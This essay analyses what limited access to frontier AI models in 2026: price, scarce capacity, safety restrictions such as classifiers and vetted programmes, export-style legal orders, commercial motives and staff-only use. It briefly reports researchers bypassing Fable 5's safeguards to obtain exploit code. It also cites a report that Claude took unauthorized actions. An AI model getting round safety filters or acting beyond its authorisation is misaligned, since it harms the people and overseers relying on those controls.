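The waits for open-weight models are approximate. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, and its weights came out 48 days after Fable 5 went on sale. On the scale Raschka used, Kimi K3 scored lower than Fable 5, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by the time its weights came out, 148 days after Fable 5 went on sale. The figures for Mythos Preview use Fable 5 as a stand-in and count from April.

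Most eligibility limits were short compared with the waits that price can cause. Google opened Carbon to everyone after 13 days, and Anthropic released a Mythos-class model after 63. If costs fall at the rates Epoch AI found, a user who can pay only a tenth of a new capability's launch cost waits seven to eleven months. Access has therefore tended to depend on permission in a model's first weeks and then on price for most of the following year.

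### Price

ChatGPT Pro is the best example in support of the claim. It cost $200 a month, ten times as much as OpenAI's Plus plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Pro plan with reasoning-optimized o1 pro mode LLM* (2024). Subscribers got unlimited use of o1, OpenAI's best model, and a "pro mode" that did more computing before it answered. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* explains that more capable AI takes significantly more computing to run. Price was the only obstacle, since nobody had to apply or pass a check.

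Claude Mythos Preview was expensive too, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. That was five times the price of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model at the time. But the organisations Anthropic approved hardly had to worry about the price, because *Project Glasswing*, the company's page for the programme that gave them access, promises up to $100 million in free use. That would cover 800 billion output tokens, and it averages nearly $2 million for each of the original organisations.

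The 2026 releases of Fable and Mythos are a cleaner test of whether price explains who gets access. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives a price of $8 and $40, the same as Fable's. The previous pair also shared a price, $10 and $50, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.1*. A customer who can afford Fable can afford Mythos, so something other than price must explain the difference in access.

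Gemini 4 Carbon was both restricted and cheap. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a business directory listing, gives its introductory price as $2 and $10, rising later to $4 and $20. Willison confirms that Carbon cost the same as Gemini 4 Argon, which Google was already selling to the public, and that both prices were due to double on December 1. For 12 days, most customers could buy Claude Opus 5.5 but not Carbon, even though Carbon ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index, one place above Opus, and cost half as much per token.

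OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, which only approved customers can buy, is a partial exception, because it costs twice as much per token as GPT-6 Astra did.

### Scarce capacity

A developer without enough chips can raise its price, ration use or turn customers away. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to include the model in its subscriptions for only two weeks. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that from June 23, subscribers would have to buy usage credits until Anthropic had enough capacity to return the model to subscriptions. A legal dispute interrupted this plan. When Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, and then had to buy credits.

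In this case, the cost of inference did limit access. Fable 5 cost an average of $3.25 per task on the Artificial Analysis index in June, so $20 of credits would pay for about six such tasks. A student on a monthly plan lost most of their access, though a company that already paid by the token would have noticed no change.

Anthropic may also have limited Mythos Preview because it lacked the capacity to serve it widely. WaveSpeedAI, which sells access to AI models, quotes a leaked Anthropic draft that calls the model "very expensive for us to serve". A company that can't serve a model widely gives up little by restricting it for safety, so the two motives are hard to separate. But Anthropic was still short of capacity in June, when it opened Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards. That suggests the safeguards mattered more to the release date than capacity did, though Fable 5's lower price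 may mean it was also cheaper to run.

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers two days after launching Kimi K3, so newcomers could not buy the access that existing subscribers had, at least through its consumer plans.

### Safety

Anthropic announced on April 7 that Mythos was too powerful for public release, The Next Web reports. The model had found thousands of unknown software flaws during internal testing. Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

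Two months after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who found a small gap in the filter would probably still not get anything dangerous.

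Google used a similar approach for Carbon, but without the long wait. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced it as Google's strongest model, and as especially strong in cybersecurity. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only a small group of defenders could use it at first. Google planned to widen access through its Fairwind Program. According to *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), the program gives organisations such as internet providers early use of Google's models to fix security flaws.

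Fairwind had more than 650 partners by then, but its conditions rule out many other organizations. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists three: applicants go through a background check, only their internal security teams may use the model, and Google requires logs of what they do. A small water company that pays an outside firm to look after its computers would have trouble qualifying, even if it needed the help.

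*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release on November 10 to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. *Google makes Gemini 4 Carbon available to developers and enterprises* (Newzroom dot Africa, 2026) reports that consumers needed a subscription to Google AI Ultra, a premium plan, so price still limited many people's access after Google lifted the safety limit.

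A safety restriction can have little effect on ordinary users, as a comparison of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 shows. On a test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable scored 74.6%, a gap Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The effect is much larger for a security researcher whose work the filters block. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, but by default they must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to check for misuse.

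OpenAI introduced new safety practices after finding that Astra, then unreleased, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By September, both OpenAI and Anthropic were offering some models to selected partners first and slowing other releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

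Anthropic went further on November 30, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, a delay reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The pause on releases has no fixed end date, and no one can pay to get around it.

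### Law

On June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

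The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says much weaker models could do the same, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did little to keep this ability from foreigners, who could get it from other models.

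The government also has a reasonable case. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards. If people could easily get around those safeguards, Fable could pose the risk that Anthropic was trying to avoid. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming.

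Nationality can now matter more than money in determining who can use a new model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A group of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait for further approval.

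Governments also get early access. An executive order of June 2 asks AI companies to give the US government new models 30 days before general release. A developer that complies has to hold back a finished model for at least that long, although it can use the time for its own testing.

### Commercial strategy

Companies rarely give commercial reasons for restricting a model, so outsiders have to infer them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners for Mythos Preview, and all three sell Claude to their cloud customers. Giving them the model early protected software that billions of people use, but it also pleased some of Anthropic's most important business partners.

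Keeping a model private also stops rivals from training on its answers. A developer that believes the accusations against Moonshot over Kimi K3 therefore has a reason to delay general release.

But competition gives companies a reason to release models to everyone sooner, because customers can choose a rival while they wait. Google gave no date for Carbon's general release when it announced the model. Anthropic took first place on the Artificial Analysis index with Fable 5.2 on November 9, and Google opened Carbon to the public the next day, though the timing may be a coincidence.

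Restricting access to a model also costs its developer money. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations probably reduced sales, unless Anthropic lacked the chips to serve more customers.

### What staff can use before release

An AI company's own staff use its new models first. If Mythos finished training in mid-February, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, Anthropic's staff were its only users for about 51 days. Staff and selected partners then had access for another 63 days before the public got Fable 5.

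Google's staff also used Carbon before outsiders could. When Google announced the model, its Chrome team had already compared Carbon's security fixes with those from another company's model and found Carbon's more than ten times better. Other teams had seen it work for days at a time on engineering jobs.

OpenAI's mathematics model shows how much a developer can do with a model that nobody else can buy. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, Retraction Watch reported that month. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Mathematicians who had spent years on one of those problems were competing with a model they couldn't buy access to, even with a research grant, though everyone can now read the results.

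The cost of that work is not public, but it was probably not a serious obstacle. Even at $1,000 per problem, all 4,000 would have cost $4 million, about 0.03% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

Developers also pay less for their own models than customers do. If Anthropic's gross margin on inference is 82%, work that costs a customer $100 costs Anthropic about $18. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a customer would have to wait about eight months to pay that little. This advantage shrinks when chips are scarce, because staff use up capacity the company could otherwise sell.

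Few figures exist for how much laboratories spend on using their own models. Stewart describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. Anthropic probably spent $5.9 billion or more on computing for training, experiments and staff use combined in the first half of 2026, but the published figures do not separate the three.

Some laboratories have begun to limit how their own staff use new models. OpenAI now reviews a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. That is a small part of the 114 days between the estimated end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, so Anthropic keeps most of its advantage.

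### Whether price keeps people out

People in rich countries use AI more, as one would expect if price were an obstacle. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* of September 2025 compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of that population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's was 0.2 times.

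Price could matter because incomes vary widely. A subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, which is 0.3% of an income of $80,000 but almost 10% of an income of $2,500. A year of ChatGPT Pro would take nearly all of the lower income.

But those countries differ in more than price. People in richer countries are also more likely to have fast internet, work at a computer and speak a language that AI models handle well. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that ChatGPT was growing faster in lower-income countries. Since ChatGPT has a free version, that growth shows strong demand for AI among people who may not be able to pay for it, but not that they can use the best models.

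Price seems to matter less to businesses that pay by the token. In Anthropic's 2025 data, the tasks that businesses used Claude for most often tended to cost more than less common ones, probably because companies pay for what they find valuable. However, the data cover only existing customers, so they would miss any business that found Claude too expensive and never signed up.

All usage data have this problem, because they show what people did but not what they wanted to do and couldn't afford. They also often combine very different kinds of use. Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, but that figure counts someone who asks a free chatbot for recipes every day the same as a programmer who runs Claude Fable 5.2 all day. Overall use can therefore spread quickly while use of the newest models becomes more unequal.

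An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could give randomly chosen people in several countries free access to a flagship model and compare their use with that of similar people who had to pay. If free access raised use much more in poorer countries, price would be a large part of the problem. If use hardly rose, better internet or training might help more.

### Time to prepare, or power for a few

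Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that society should use the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available to prepare for it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she calls this period an "adaptation buffer". Preventing a capability from spreading gets harder as the cost of reproducing it falls, and would eventually require very intrusive controls on ordinary computing. Toner therefore thinks governments should expect the capability to spread and use the buffer to strengthen defences.

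Pilz and colleagues similarly conclude that the companies that spend most on computing usually discover new capabilities first, so they can warn others about what is coming. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* makes the same case for giving hospitals, governments and telephone companies early access, so they can improve their defences before new threats arrive.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and warned in September that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, rivalled it in hacking. Defenders therefore had a buffer of about five months, which is a rough guide to how long such buffers last. The estimate relies on Anthropic's judgment of a competitor's model, but it is close to the six-to-seven-month lag that Epoch AI measured for cybersecurity.

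Five months is enough to find and fix many flaws, but a fix protects only the people who install it. A hospital that updates its equipment once a year may get no benefit. Attackers can also use a fix to locate the flaw it repairs, which is how GLM-5.3 produced its attacks on Firefox. For biological threats the buffer may need to be much longer, since developing and stockpiling a vaccine can take years.

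Cost can also keep defenders from using the time well. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* says defenders have had to choose between large frontier models that could be expensive to deploy and smaller open-weight models that might struggle with complex flaws. Anthropic's $100 million in credits helped with the cost, but only for the organisations it selected.

The main objection to Toner's view is that the time some people use to prepare also gives others exclusive power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that a small group with sole access to very capable AI could use it to seize power, for example by planning better than its opponents or breaking into their systems. They recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent groups so that none has an overwhelming advantage.

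On this view, the most worrying part of the Mythos release is the period before April 7, when only Anthropic had a model that could find thousands of unknown flaws. There is no evidence that Anthropic misused it, but outsiders had little chance to check, and would have had as little with a less scrupulous company. Project Glasswing reduced the problem by bringing in other organisations, though many were already among the world's most powerful companies.

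Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun doing this. Evaluators could tell the public or a government what a secret model can do and how staff use it, which would make abuse harder to hide. These evaluations would not help a small company or a poor country that needs the model for its own work.

How much the two concerns conflict depends on what a developer holds back. With Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic restricts some kinds of hacking and biology work but sells almost everything else to anyone who can pay. Defenders get a head start, and other users lose little. When a developer holds back a whole model, as OpenAI did with its mathematics model, people also lose uses that pose no danger. Filters restrict less, but they depend on telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's decision to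 pause new releases suggests that it doesn't yet trust its filters with a stronger model.
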